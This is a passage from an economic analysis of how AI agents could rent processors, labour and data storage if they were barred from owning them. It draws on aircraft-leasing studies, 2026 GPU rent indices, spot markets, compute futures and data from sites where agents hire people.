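Suppliers sometimes ration processors instead of raising the price. Suppose the rent is $2.50 but only 1,500 processors are available. The $10,000 agent hires all of them for $3,750 an hour and leaves $6,250 unspent, so its bite is 70 per cent. An agent with $1 million an hour would also get 1,500, for a bite of 99.7 per cent. The formula that compares user cost with rent would wrongly give 20 per cent for both. Anyone testing a cap therefore has to find out how many processors a customer can get, as well as the rental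 price.

The rule for sharing out scarce capacity then matters more than the budget. A supplier might serve customers in order of arrival, favour existing ones or hold a lottery. Roth describes systems that allocate things without prices. Boston and New York City assign public school places this way. Most countries forbid selling kidneys for transplant, and American clearinghouses instead arrange exchanges between donors and patients. Under rules like these, a rich agent gets no more than a poor one, and a new agent may get nothing if the rule favours existing customers.

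Rationing can also start and end within a day. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) models a fleet of processors that runs AI models for regular users and sells the capacity they don't use as spot capacity, hired for short periods without a commitment. The amount for hire depends on how busy the regular users are. An agent might find thousands of processors at night and hardly any in the afternoon, even if the listed prices stay the same.

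In the model, the agent also benefits because a supplier that can sell its spare capacity loses less by keeping some, and so installs more machines. In the paper's example, where a processor costs its supplier $2.50 an hour, the optimal probability of a shortage for regular users is between 5.8 and 7.7 per cent without a spot market. It falls to between 3.0 and 4.0 per cent when spare capacity is worth half of what would cover a machine's cost by itself. Renters' demand can therefore increase the supply available to them, but only after suppliers have had time to respond.

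### Many copies hiring at once

Copies of an AI agent may run on the same model, watch the same prices and reach the same conclusion within seconds. An agent starting a small business might therefore have to consider that thousands of copies are starting the same one at the same time, which a person seldom has to do.

Suppose ten copies each have $1,000 an hour to spend in the market where the rent doubles at 4,000 processors. Each copy calculates that, if it were the only one hiring, it could rent 366 processors at $2.73. If all ten place that order together, they ask for about 3,660 processors and the rent rises to $4.79, which would bring each copy's bill to $1,755. They have to cut their orders, and each ends up with about 247 processors at $4.05, the same result as if one agent had spent the whole $10,000. The bite on each copy is 51 per cent instead of the 27 per cent it expected, so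 a shallow market affects even a small agent if enough others like it are hiring.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies a simpler form of the problem. Several agents that cannot communicate decide separately, round after round, whether to request one unit of a resource with a fixed capacity. If the requests fit within the capacity, every agent that asked is served. Otherwise the system overloads, which can happen even if no agent is greedy. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the same failure with five agents on a shared server, whose requests are individually reasonable but together exceed what the server can handle.

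More information does not always stop AI agents from crowding onto the same resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested agents that chose between two resources, A and B. Agents based on the models Luna and Haiku still crowded together after being told that nine of them were competing. The researchers then gave each agent a private random number and told those with a number below 0.22 to choose B, while the rest could choose freely. With Luna, the agents that were free to choose also sent 47 of their 87 requests to B, leaving some of A unused. Only a rule that fixed every agent's choice worked well. Agents based on Haiku and on a third model, Sol, followed it exactly and completed an average of 7.46 out of a possible eight requests, though Sol's agents had spread themselves out even without a rule.

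Making the agents more diverse does not reliably prevent these failures. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) varied both the mix of models and whether the agents learned from experience. When resources were scarce, diversity and individual learning both made overloads more likely. Whether they helped or harmed overall depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents.

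These experiments had only a few agents and rents that did not rise with demand, so they probably overstate the danger in a real market, where rising prices discourage latecomers. Copies that work for the same principal can also easily avoid the misjudgement by letting one of them hire for all. This does not make the market any deeper, and ten coordinated copies would still get 2,470 processors between them.

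### Thin markets and leased aircraft

In a thick market, an agent that can't get enough from one supplier can more easily find another, and an owner with too many processors can more easily find a buyer. Aircraft are well suited to measuring how much a thick market helps, because records exist of each one's first flight, operators and eventual scrapping.

Gavazza (2011), in *The Role of Trading Frictions in Real Asset Markets*, tested whether thin markets make aircraft harder to sell. Of the world's 12,409 passenger aircraft more than two years old, only 720 changed hands in the year to April 2003. Only 21 used Boeing 747s changed hands that year. An airline needs pilots, mechanics and spare parts for each type it flies, so the likely buyers of an aircraft are mostly airlines that already fly that type.

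Gavazza combined aircraft histories with records of flying hours from 1990 to 2002, appraisers' prices from 1967 to 2003 and actual American sale prices from 1978 to 1991. He measured market thickness by the number of aircraft of a type, or by the number of airlines that operated it, and followed each type as these numbers changed. The Boeing 737, for example, went from 38 operators in 1973 to 345 in 2003. A boom in air travel could increase both the number of aircraft and the hours they fly, which would look like an effect of thickness, so Gavazza used supply-side changes in thickness, such as those caused by aluminium prices, strikes, and manufacturers' falling costs as they gained experience.

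When the number of aircraft of a type rose by 10 per cent, the chance that a given aircraft would change hands rose by 1.9 per cent. That estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Counting operators instead of aircraft gives a clearer result, with the chance rising by 3.3 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in operators. With 10 per cent more aircraft of a type, the aircraft also flew 1.9 per cent more hours, their average price was 2.7 per cent higher, and sale prices varied 1.5 per cent less around the average. Airlines with aircraft in thinner markets kept them longer, even when business was poor, because a buyer was hard to find.

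A companion paper, *Leasing and Secondary Markets* (Gavazza, 2011), compares renters with owners directly. It covers 3,091 wide-body passenger aircraft in service in April 2003, of which airlines leased 707 and owned the rest. After adjusting for age, model and engine, Gavazza found that airlines had held the leased aircraft for 34 months less than the owned ones. Part of this gap arose because airlines with unstable business prefer to lease. When Gavazza compared aircraft within the same airline, the airline had held its leased aircraft for 21 months less than its owned ones, a difference of 38 per cent.

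Leased aircraft also flew 6.5 per cent more hours in the same kind of comparison. About a third of the difference arose because fewer of them stood idle all year, and the rest because those in use flew more. An airline with too little work could return a leased aircraft to the lessor, which found another airline for it. An owner had to find a buyer and bear the cost of selling, so many owners kept the aircraft and flew it less. Gavazza estimates that cost at about 16 per cent of the price, the figure at which his model best fits the data. He argues that the extra hours do not come from airlines overworking aircraft they do not own, partly because leases take account of hours flown and partly because airlines were most likely to give up the leased aircraft they used least.

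Leasing an aircraft cost on average about 20 per cent more than the implicit rent on an owned one. By the bite formula, an airline with a fixed budget that had to lease its whole fleet would have about 17 per cent fewer aircraft. If each aircraft flew 6.5 per cent more, the airline would lose only about 11 per cent of its flying hours. This calculation is rough because the 6.5 per cent figure comes from airlines that chose which aircraft to lease, but it suggests that the rental premium alone can overstate the loss from a ban on owning.

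The same mechanism should apply to processors. An agent that owns a common design will find a buyer more easily than one that owns a rare design, and an agent that rents can stop paying when it runs out of work. The numbers will differ because airlines lease aircraft for four to eight years at a time and someone has to inspect and deliver each one, whereas an agent can hire a processor over the internet for an hour. A cloud company should therefore find its next user much faster than an aircraft lessor does.

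But owners of processors may suffer more from a slow sale than airlines do. An aircraft can fly for decades, while *AI Token Futures Market* puts the time between processor generations at 18 to 24 months. Gavazza's later study found that business jets take about eight months to sell. If the $30,000 processor took that long and its price fell steadily towards $20,000 over the year, the owner would lose about $6,700 while waiting for a buyer.

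The aircraft studies are less useful for judging how far an agent's own orders would raise the rent. Gavazza notes that nobody can measure bid-ask spreads or depth for such assets, so the number of aircraft has to serve as a proxy. The estimates describe how trade changes as a fleet grows over the years and don't provide a value of *D* for a customer that wants to hire a tenth of the fleet tomorrow.

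## Renting computing power in 2026

An agent can rent computing power over the internet more easily than almost any other resource, but in early 2026 many suppliers had none left. When SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find processors, looked for 64 H100 or H200 processors, half of the suppliers it asked had sold out. By the end of the year, some AI companies were trying to rent out processors they no longer needed. Whether an agent can rent the processors that a cap forbids it to own therefore depends on when it needs them and how far ahead it plans.

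### Four ways to hire it

Spot capacity is whatever computing power a supplier has idle. It is usually cheap, but the supplier can take it back at short notice. On-demand capacity has a fixed hourly price, and customers can normally keep it for as long as they pay. Reserved capacity commits both sides for a term such as a year. Customers can also pay per model call, sending text to a model that another company runs and paying for the amount of text that goes in and comes out.

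On-demand prices are a poor guide to how much computing power is available. SemiAnalysis explains that suppliers keep prices fixed for long periods while they watch how many of their processors are busy. They cut the price if too many are idle and raise it once they are sure that customers will pay more. Between changes, a supplier may go from hundreds of free processors to none at the same price.

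Most rental spending goes to reserved capacity. Large suppliers prefer terms of at least a year, and customers who sign for that long typically pay about 25 per cent in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Renting a thousand H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs about $20.6 million, so the deposit would be about $5.1 million. That is far less than the purchase price, but an agent has to save the deposit first, so a cap that also counted money could prevent the agent from reserving chips as well as buying them.

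Paying per model call suits an agent that mainly needs to think. Many agents run on closed models, whose developers do not release the files needed to run them elsewhere. Such an agent would have to pay the developer for every call even if it owned processors, so a ban on owning them does not restrict its own reasoning.

The price of model calls can also move differently from processor rents. Model suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during 2026 while processor rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. These changes helped agents that buy model calls but hurt those that hire processors.

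Suppliers may limit how many tokens a customer can buy even when prices are low. SemiAnalysis spent an average of about $5 per million tokens in one week in early 2026. At that price, an agent with $10,000 to spend each hour could buy two billion tokens an hour if the supplier allowed it. But when computing power ran short, model suppliers restricted customers instead of charging them more. BCG, a consultancy, describes request limits, queues and deliberate slowdowns. Several suppliers then moved from flat subscriptions to charging for use. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic began moving business customers to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge per token. Charging for use lets an agent with more money buy more tokens, up to the supplier's limit.

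### Amazon's spot market and the cost of interruption

Amazon opened the best-known spot market for computing in December 2009. Customers bid the most they would pay for an hour on a machine. Amazon published a spot price that changed from time to time, and anyone who bid above it got a machine at the spot price. If the price then rose above the bid, Amazon shut the machine down. From 2015, it gave two minutes' warning.

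Amazon did not disclose how it set the spot price, though this system looked like an auction in which the price reflected supply and demand. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013) concluded from published price histories that customers' bids usually did not determine the price. Most of the time, it was probably a random number within a narrow range, produced by a hidden minimum price that Amazon kept changing. To support this, they built a model of such a process, which generated prices consistent with the real ones. Their finding means that a calm spot price was weak evidence of plentiful supply, since the price could stay in its usual range whether Amazon had few idle machines or many.

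In late 2017 Amazon changed the system so that prices moved gradually with longer-term trends in supply and demand. Customers no longer had to bid, and interruptions came mainly when Amazon needed the machines back. The smoother price is easier to plan around, but it gives less warning of an interruption. A rich agent can no longer keep its machines by bidding high, so it has to pay for on-demand or reserved capacity to be safer from interruption.

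Interruptions raise the real cost of spot capacity because they destroy work. An agent can limit the damage by saving its progress regularly, but it loses whatever it did since the last save and spends more time restarting. The price that matters is therefore

effective spot price = posted price / share of paid hours whose work is kept

At a posted spot price of $1.50 an hour, an agent that keeps the work from 80 per cent of the hours it rents pays about $1.88 for each useful hour. If on-demand capacity costs $2.50 an hour, spot capacity is cheaper as long as the agent keeps the work from more than 60 per cent of its hours.

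That share can fall quickly on large jobs. When many machines train one AI model together, losing one machine often stops them all. Suppose each machine is interrupted about once every 100 hours, independently of the others, and each interruption sets the whole job back half an hour. With ten machines, the job stops about once every ten hours, so the agent keeps 95 per cent of its work and pays $1.58 for each useful hour. With a hundred machines, it stops about once an hour, so the agent keeps only half of its work and pays $3.00, more than the on-demand price. The real loss may be smaller, because a supplier that reclaims many machines at once would cause fewer stops. Jobs that split into many independent pieces avoid most of the problem, because losing one machine delays only the piece it was running.

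Even the posted price can be high. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found customers competing for Amazon's spot capacity at $14 an hour per B200, the Nvidia processor that succeeded the H100.

### Rents by processor and length of contract

A transaction price is what a customer paid, while an advertised price is what a supplier asks, even if it has nothing left to rent. In mid-October 2026, the index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes. An agent with a budget of $10,000 an hour could rent about 3,650 H100s at the lower price and about 2,830 at the higher one, if that many were available. The $0.79 difference does not reliably measure the discount customers negotiate, because the two figures come from different suppliers and periods.

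Advertised prices also vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found offers for an H100 from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, with small suppliers and marketplaces at the bottom and the largest cloud companies at the top. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor that does most AI work.) Privately negotiated prices are even harder to compare. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that two companies can pay very different rents for identical capacity without either knowing. An agent that can collect a hundred quotes in a minute may do better than a person in such a market, though the cheapest suppliers may have only a few machines.

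Rents rose most for the newest processors. Ornn, a company that tracks processor rents, publishes an index for the B200, which the investor Tunguz reports climbed from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. By early December it was $8.92, nearly four times the March figure, according to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. Other providers recorded smaller increases. In the three months to early December, SemiAnalysis' index rose by 20 per cent, while Ornn's rose by 40 per cent. Silicon Data, another index provider, put the rise in B200 spot rents from May to November at 28 per cent, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. These differences are large enough to change any estimate of a cap's effect.

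Older processors were much less affected. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compares the median on-demand prices that 75 suppliers advertised in October 2024 and November 2026. The median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. For the group that includes the H100 it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for still older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of suppliers and models changed over those two years, so the medians do not track a fixed set of machines. They still suggest that an agent whose work runs well on old chips could avoid most of the increase.

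The newest rents in the table also include market-implied estimates for the B200 and the slightly later B300, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Processor and terms | Rent per hour | Date in 2026 | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $2.10–2.70 | April | Survey of contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | 16 October | Transactions | EconoTimes |
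| H100, on-demand | $3.53 (median) | 12–18 October | Advertised | EconoTimes |
| Newest chips, on-demand | $5.45 (median) | November | Advertised | Sarı |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index | $6.62 | Early December | Index | Сизов |
| B200, Ornn index | $8.92 | Early December | Index | Сизов |
| B200 | $9.52 | 28 November | Implied | EconoTimes |
| B300 | $10.85 | 28 November | Implied | EconoTimes |

Longer commitments cost much less per hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by their annual price per megawatt of AI data centre, mostly using figures suppliers disclosed. SemiAnalysis's figure of roughly 24,000 Nvidia GB300 processors per 50 megawatts, or 480 per megawatt, allows a rough conversion to hourly rents.

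| Commitment | Payment per megawatt per year | Approximate rent per processor-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, as estimated by HSBC) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| Three years (IREN) | More than $20 million | More than $4.75 |
| Five years (contracts of IREN and Nscale) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |

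The conversion is approximate because other processors use different amounts of power. The contracts differ both in length and in when their suppliers signed them.

These prices allow a rough estimate of how much computing capacity an agent would lose under an ownership cap. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost of building a megawatt, spread over five years, at between $8.6 million and $11.4 million a year. Suppose interest, electricity and other running costs bring the owner's total to $15 million a year. For the same money, an agent that could not own would get about 62 per cent less capacity if it rented for a few months at a time, 20 per cent less on the most expensive of the five-year contracts, and no less on the cheaper ones. The five-year comparison is fairer, because buying a data centre also commits money for years, and an agent that needs processors for three months would rarely want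 to own them. An ownership cap does not forbid long leases, so only an agent that cannot get one would have to pay the high short-term price.

### Shortage in the spring, spare chips in the autumn

SemiAnalysis' composite H100 index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 an hour from October 2025 to March 2026, even though on-demand H100s sold out in February. SemiAnalysis combines quotes from many suppliers with surveys of contract prices, rejects implausible jumps and carries a missing supplier's last price forward for a while. These are sensible ways to produce a stable index, but an agent can learn little from the index about whether any GPUs are available to rent.

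That spring, SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that some of the largest specialist suppliers no longer rented out single machines. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Others renewed H100 contracts at the rents they had agreed two or three years earlier, which kept those machines off the market. Some renters divided up their clusters (groups of machines wired together to work on one job) and sublet the parts.

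Customers with on-demand machines also refused to give them up even after suppliers raised prices, so renters can hoard machines in practice.

SemiAnalysis brokers rentals and sells price data, so it may benefit from a dramatic account. But the renewals and long waiting times fit the rise in contract rents, and the 64-processor search is the most direct evidence of the market's depth from that period.

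By late November the reports had become mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic handed back rented chips and that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell processors (the family that includes the B200) from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who in December described AI startups quietly trying to rent out servers.

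But the main rent indices did not collapse. An executive at Ornn told TechCrunch that on-demand rents had dipped only once, and slightly, when new American rules cut off some Chinese customers. Сизов reports that the head of one supplier estimated that about a gigawatt of capacity might return to the market as a result, and did not expect a large glut. At 480 processors per megawatt, that would be nearly half a million processors. SpaceX's reduced rent was still higher than any of the B200 figures in the table, so a very expensive supplier could cut its price while the average held steady. An agent would probably have found processors more easily in early December than in March, but at a higher price.

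### Why nobody can store a processor-hour

Computing power cannot be stored, so an hour of processor time that nobody uses is lost. At any moment, customers can use only what the installed machines can supply, and a jump in demand leads to higher prices, queues or both. In the oil market, storage reduces price jumps because a trader who expects a shortage can fill a tank now and sell later, which raises the price today and lowers it during the shortage.

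The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets in contracts on commodities, compares computing power to electricity, which also has to be used as it is produced. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC asks for evidence on whether computing power can be stored and how its price behaves compared with those of older commodities. Tunguz found that jumps in the B200 rent tended to coincide with the release of major AI models, as would be expected if new models brought in new users before suppliers could add machines. However, a few releases in a rising market are not enough to establish the cause.

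An agent has some substitutes for storing computing power. It can do a calculation early and keep the answer, or put off work that is not urgent. It can also keep processors, which preserve its ability to compute later, although any unused hours are lost. Owning processors has a real advantage because the owner knows they will still be there next month, but reserved capacity provides much the same assurance without ownership. An agent that signed a one-year contract for H100s at $1.70 in October 2025 would have kept using them throughout the spring shortage.

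A reservation protects the buyer only if the supplier delivers. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a claim on a good that can't be stored, loses value as new processors appear, and might not be delivered. The paper proposes a pricing formula that accounts for all three features and applies it to an H100 contract running through the arrival of the B200. A reservation from a supplier more likely to default should therefore cost less than the same reservation from a more reliable one, and part of the low rent on some long contracts may be compensation for that risk.

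Computing hours cannot be stored and delivered later, so today's rent limits next year's rent less than today's oil price limits next year's oil price. In Silicon Data's figures, B200 spot rents rose by 28 per cent from May to November, while rents on 12-month contracts rose by 22 per cent and those on 24-month contracts by 14 per cent. A natural explanation is that renters and providers both expected new machines to ease the shortage eventually.

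### Futures on processor rents

A futures contract lets two parties agree today on a price for a later date. CME Group, a large American exchange operator, planned to start trading futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 processor-hours, or one processor for an average month, and traders would be able to deal up to 36 months ahead. When a contract ends, one side pays the other in cash based on an index from Silicon Data, and neither side delivers computing power.

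Suppose an agent expects to need 100 H100s next March and buys 100 March contracts at $2.80 an hour. If the index has risen to $3.50 when they expire, the agent receives $0.70 for each of its 73,000 processor-hours, or $51,100. That would cover the extra rent, provided the agent's own rent rises as much as the index does. The contracts would give a renter some of the protection against rising rents that an owner has. Because they pay only cash, they would not help the agent find 100 processors in a month when every supplier had sold out.

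An earlier attempt to trade computing power failed. In 2014 the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange let companies buy and sell spare capacity, but the general-purpose processors of the time were too difficult to standardize and combining capacity from different suppliers was too expensive, according to The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026). A cash-settled contract on a single popular chip avoids some of these problems.

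The CFTC still has doubts. It notes that price data are scarce because suppliers and customers set most rents in private. Some indices also rely on list prices that suppliers control. A large supplier could in principle buy futures, raise its list price and profit from the change in the index. The regulator asked for public comment in August and received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). CME's chief executive objected to the long review because Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

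On 21 September the CFTC told CME that it needed another 45 days, until 9 November, to review its computing-power futures (Eastmoney, *CFTC延长审查期限，算力期货上市受阻*, 2026). It then reportedly delayed approval again (Eastmoney, *美国商品期货交易委员会据称推迟批准AI算力期货交易*, 2026). For now, an agent that wants a fixed rent from these markets has to sign a long contract.

### The largest AI developers rent too

Serious power over AI does not appear to require owning processors, since many leading developers have relied on other companies' machines. OpenAI reported in 2020 that it had trained all versions of GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

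The contracts have since become much larger. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers dominate the market for leases of four or five years, and that a single deal can cover about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s, or more. These leases make up a very large part of specialist suppliers' business. Big cloud companies often lease the cluster from a smaller supplier and rent it to the developer. The smaller supplier can then borrow cheaply because the cloud company has excellent credit.

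Companies with great resources of their own also rent computing power. Cape Fear Advisors list Microsoft and Nvidia among IREN's customers, and Anthropic and Google among SpaceX's. Even Nvidia, which designs the processors, evidently sometimes finds it worthwhile to pay another company to run them. The deals do not show what share of its total computing power a developer leases. That share could be small for a company such as Google and close to all of it for a young one. Still, the deals are strong evidence that an organization can train and run leading AI models on machines it doesn't own.

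The evidence is weaker for the claim that an ownership cap would change nothing. Developers that take these leases often choose the storage and networking, install their own software and keep the whole cluster for years. This is close to owning the cluster and very different from renting strangers' spare machines by the hour. Suppliers agree to such terms because the tenant, or the cloud company in the middle, can credibly promise billions of dollars. An agent with no history might not get the lease, even if it had the same money this month.

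Ending a processor lease can also be easier than selling owned processors, as with aircraft. SpaceX's customers can end their leases with 90 days' notice after an initial period, so Anthropic could return chips during a glut of unsold servers.

### What an agent could hire in an hour, a week or a year

Bandi (2026), in *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, estimates that the AI computing equipment installed at the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. An agent spending $10,000 an hour would account for at most about 0.02 per cent of that. But other customers have already committed to most of the machines, which limits how much such an agent can rent.

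The amounts below are rough estimates for recent AI processors and assume that suppliers accept the agent as a customer. The spring estimates rest mainly on what SemiAnalysis' staff and contacts found when they tried to rent capacity. The December estimates are more speculative because the reports of spare capacity they rely on seldom give quantities.

| Time available | Spring 2026 | Early December 2026 |
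|---|---|---|
| An hour | None to a few dozen | Dozens to a few hundred |
| A week | Dozens to a few hundred | Hundreds to a few thousand |
| A year | Thousands, after a wait of about five months | Thousands, probably after a shorter wait |

An agent that needs computing power within an hour can rent only from suppliers where it already has an account and that have machines switched on and idle. An agent that wanted a thousand H100s for an afternoon in March 2026 would very probably have failed to get them at any ordinary price. IntuitionLabs notes that Amazon's H100 machines can form clusters of up to 20,000 processors, but this is the maximum the design supports and doesn't show how many are idle and available to a new customer.

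A week gives the agent time to contact brokers and negotiate with companies that want to sublet. In the spring, the extra time helped little because few contracts were ending and their holders usually renewed them. By December, startups with too many servers and SpaceX, with its returned chips, could plausibly have supplied thousands of chips between them.

For a year-long rental, money and credit matter more than the supply of idle machines. Under the five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors describe, $10,000 an hour would rent about 2,250 to 4,300 processors. Leasing 24,000 would cost about $485 million to $935 million a year, which a leading AI developer could afford but very few others could.

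Being allowed to own processors would not have helped an agent that needed them within a week during the spring shortage. Server makers had raised their prices, and new Blackwell installations would not be ready until June or July. The agents that had processors in March had bought or reserved them the previous autumn. An ownership cap would have prevented the purchases but still allowed the reservations.

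## Hiring labour, storage and services

Many plans need people as well as processors, for example to photograph a shop, repair a machine or sign for a delivery. Nobody can legally own another person, so every agent has to hire its labour. An ownership cap therefore has no effect on whom an agent hires or what wage it pays. A thin labour market may still keep an agent from finding the workers it wants, but raising the cap would not help.

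A cap that covers goods, company shares and data, but not money, can affect labour indirectly. Without a cap, an agent could get a trained team by buying the firm that employs it, although the employees could still resign. It could also own a robot that does a worker's job. Under the cap, the agent would have to hire the workers one by one or pay the firm for its services.

### Sites where agents hire people

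RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for paid tasks. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates. An agent can connect its own software to the site, then either find and message someone suitable or post a task for anyone to apply. The site holds the payment in escrow until the client has seen proof of the work, such as a photograph, and approved it.

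Far more people have registered than have found work. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries but gives no number of completed tasks. According to *RentAHuman*, a company profile by the startup investor Y Combinator, the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user a month.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Some listings sought hundreds of workers, so together they offered 12,049 places. Clients had filled 295. The paper compares this figure with the 303 listings, but it must be a count of places, since nine listings account for 194 of the 295. On that reading, clients had filled about 2.4 per cent of the places.

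The site marked 37 of the listings as completed, but 35 of those had no workers. Clients can close a listing whether or not anyone has done the work, so the "completed" label is poor evidence that a job took place.

The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, more than four for every place, so the places stayed empty mainly because clients didn't accept people. One of the researchers applied for a small job, did it and sent in a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered his time at $5 an hour and heard from no agents in two days.

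By the end of May, RentAHuman had more listings, but there was still no record of finished work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 980, more than half of which clients had cancelled. Removing advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything left 779 tasks, including the only listing on a rival site, Human Pages. Another rival, GoHireHumans, had no listings. In August the two rivals had four open listings between them. Almost all the evidence on agents hiring people therefore comes from one young website, and the review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against generalizing before others have repeated the measurements on other platforms.

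It is also unclear how many of the clients are agents. Of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 display names. The labels may undercount software. In February, 99 of the 303 listings arrived through channels meant for programs, and the site labelled all 99 as "human", though people can use those channels too. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé (2026, *Hire a human*) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. One such person was a Hungarian artist who paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

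### Fees, clients and the size of the market

Freelance platforms built for human clients are much larger. Upwork (2026) reported that clients bought $914 million of work through its platform in the third quarter, or about $414,000 an hour. An agent that spent $10,000 an hour there would account for 2.4 per cent of the total. That is a large share for one client, but the agent would probably not exhaust the supply of workers unless it hired them all in one field. In November, Upwork put its marketplace inside several leading AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026). This should make it easier for AI assistants to find freelancers for their users.

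Upwork's revenue of $186 million was about 20 per cent of the value of the work. A smaller service that lets agents hire people in Russia adds 20 per cent to the worker's pay, according to its entry on Glama, a directory of tools for agents. The client pays the whole sum into escrow in advance. With that fee, hiring a hundred people at $25 each would cost $3,000. If the cap also covered money and let the agent hold only $1,000, the agent could hire 33 people at a time, and another 33 each time it earned another $1,000.

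These services accept agents as clients by design, but an agent cannot be a party to a contract. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, argues that the contracting party must be the developer, the account holder or the platform, and that nobody has settled which. The lawyer found that payments on RentAHuman ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which usually require a person or company with an account. According to the site, tasks were also not available in Iran, so an agent that needs someone there would have to look elsewhere, however many profiles the site has.

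### Routine tasks, local errands and trusted roles

The market is thickest for simple tasks that people can do from anywhere. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, half of the listings had at least 29 applicants, one had 7,815, and the median payment was $25. Workers could do about 92 per cent of the tasks remotely, so the sample provides little evidence of how easily an agent can find a person in a particular place.

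Location thins the market quickly. Suppose that one in a hundred of RentAHuman's 787,000 profiles is in the right country, one in fifty of those is in the right city, and one in twenty of those is free this afternoon. The agent then has about eight people to choose from, and possibly none if the job needs an electrician.

Agents may need local workers more often than human clients do. YeckehZaare found that 75 per cent of the tasks labelled as coming from agents or bots required someone to act in the physical world, compared with 45 per cent of those labelled as human. That would make sense, because agents can do much of the online work themselves. But YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis, since 30 of the 72 agent tasks were research fieldwork and a few clients had posted many of them.

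The supply of scarce skills is harder to judge. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that the site concentrates on tasks anyone can do. Clients also post jobs in photography, security audits and software testing, but a posting doesn't show that anyone qualified took the job. Upwork says its business is moving towards more complex work and larger clients, which suggests that many skilled freelancers are available. Even so, $914 million covers many professions. An agent faces a thin market if only a few dozen people can repair the instrument it needs fixed, and offering more money will not quickly increase their number.

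The market is probably thinnest for trusted roles, such as a company director or an engineer who certifies that a bridge is safe. Many cheap workers cannot replace one person with the right licence. People in these roles can also lose their licence or reputation if a client misuses their work, so they have reason to find out who the client is. RentAHuman gave workers no reliable way to tell whether a client was a person or a program, which would matter to a director even if it may not matter to someone paid $10 to photograph a shop. No study has measured how often people in trusted roles accept work from agents.

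For labour, the claim that an agent can hire everything that matters is weakest where the agent needs a particular person. That weakness gives little support to an ownership cap, because the cap does not make that person harder to hire.

### Storage and the cost of leaving

An agent could, by contrast, easily own data storage, but storage is also easy to rent. The large cloud companies publish their prices, open an account within minutes and let an ordinary customer store practically any amount. In 2025 Amazon's list price for standard storage in its main American region started at $0.023 per gigabyte per month, so ten terabytes cost $230 a month.

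Owning drives can be much cheaper than renting storage. Suppose the agent could keep three copies of the same data on its own drives for $50 a month, including electricity and the loss of value. By the formula used for processors, a ban on owning storage would then have a bite of 78 per cent. This overstates the loss if the cloud company's service is more reliable than the agent's drives. The ban would also have almost no bite on the whole plan of an agent that spends $10,000 an hour, or $7.3 million a month, because owning the drives would save it only $180 a month.

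A rented store is harder to leave than to enter. Amazon charged nothing to receive data in 2025, but sending it out over the internet cost $0.09 per gigabyte for the first ten terabytes a month, after a small free allowance. Removing the whole ten terabytes would cost about $890, nearly four months' rent. The true price therefore depends on how long the data stay:

effective monthly price = monthly price + cost of moving out / months stored

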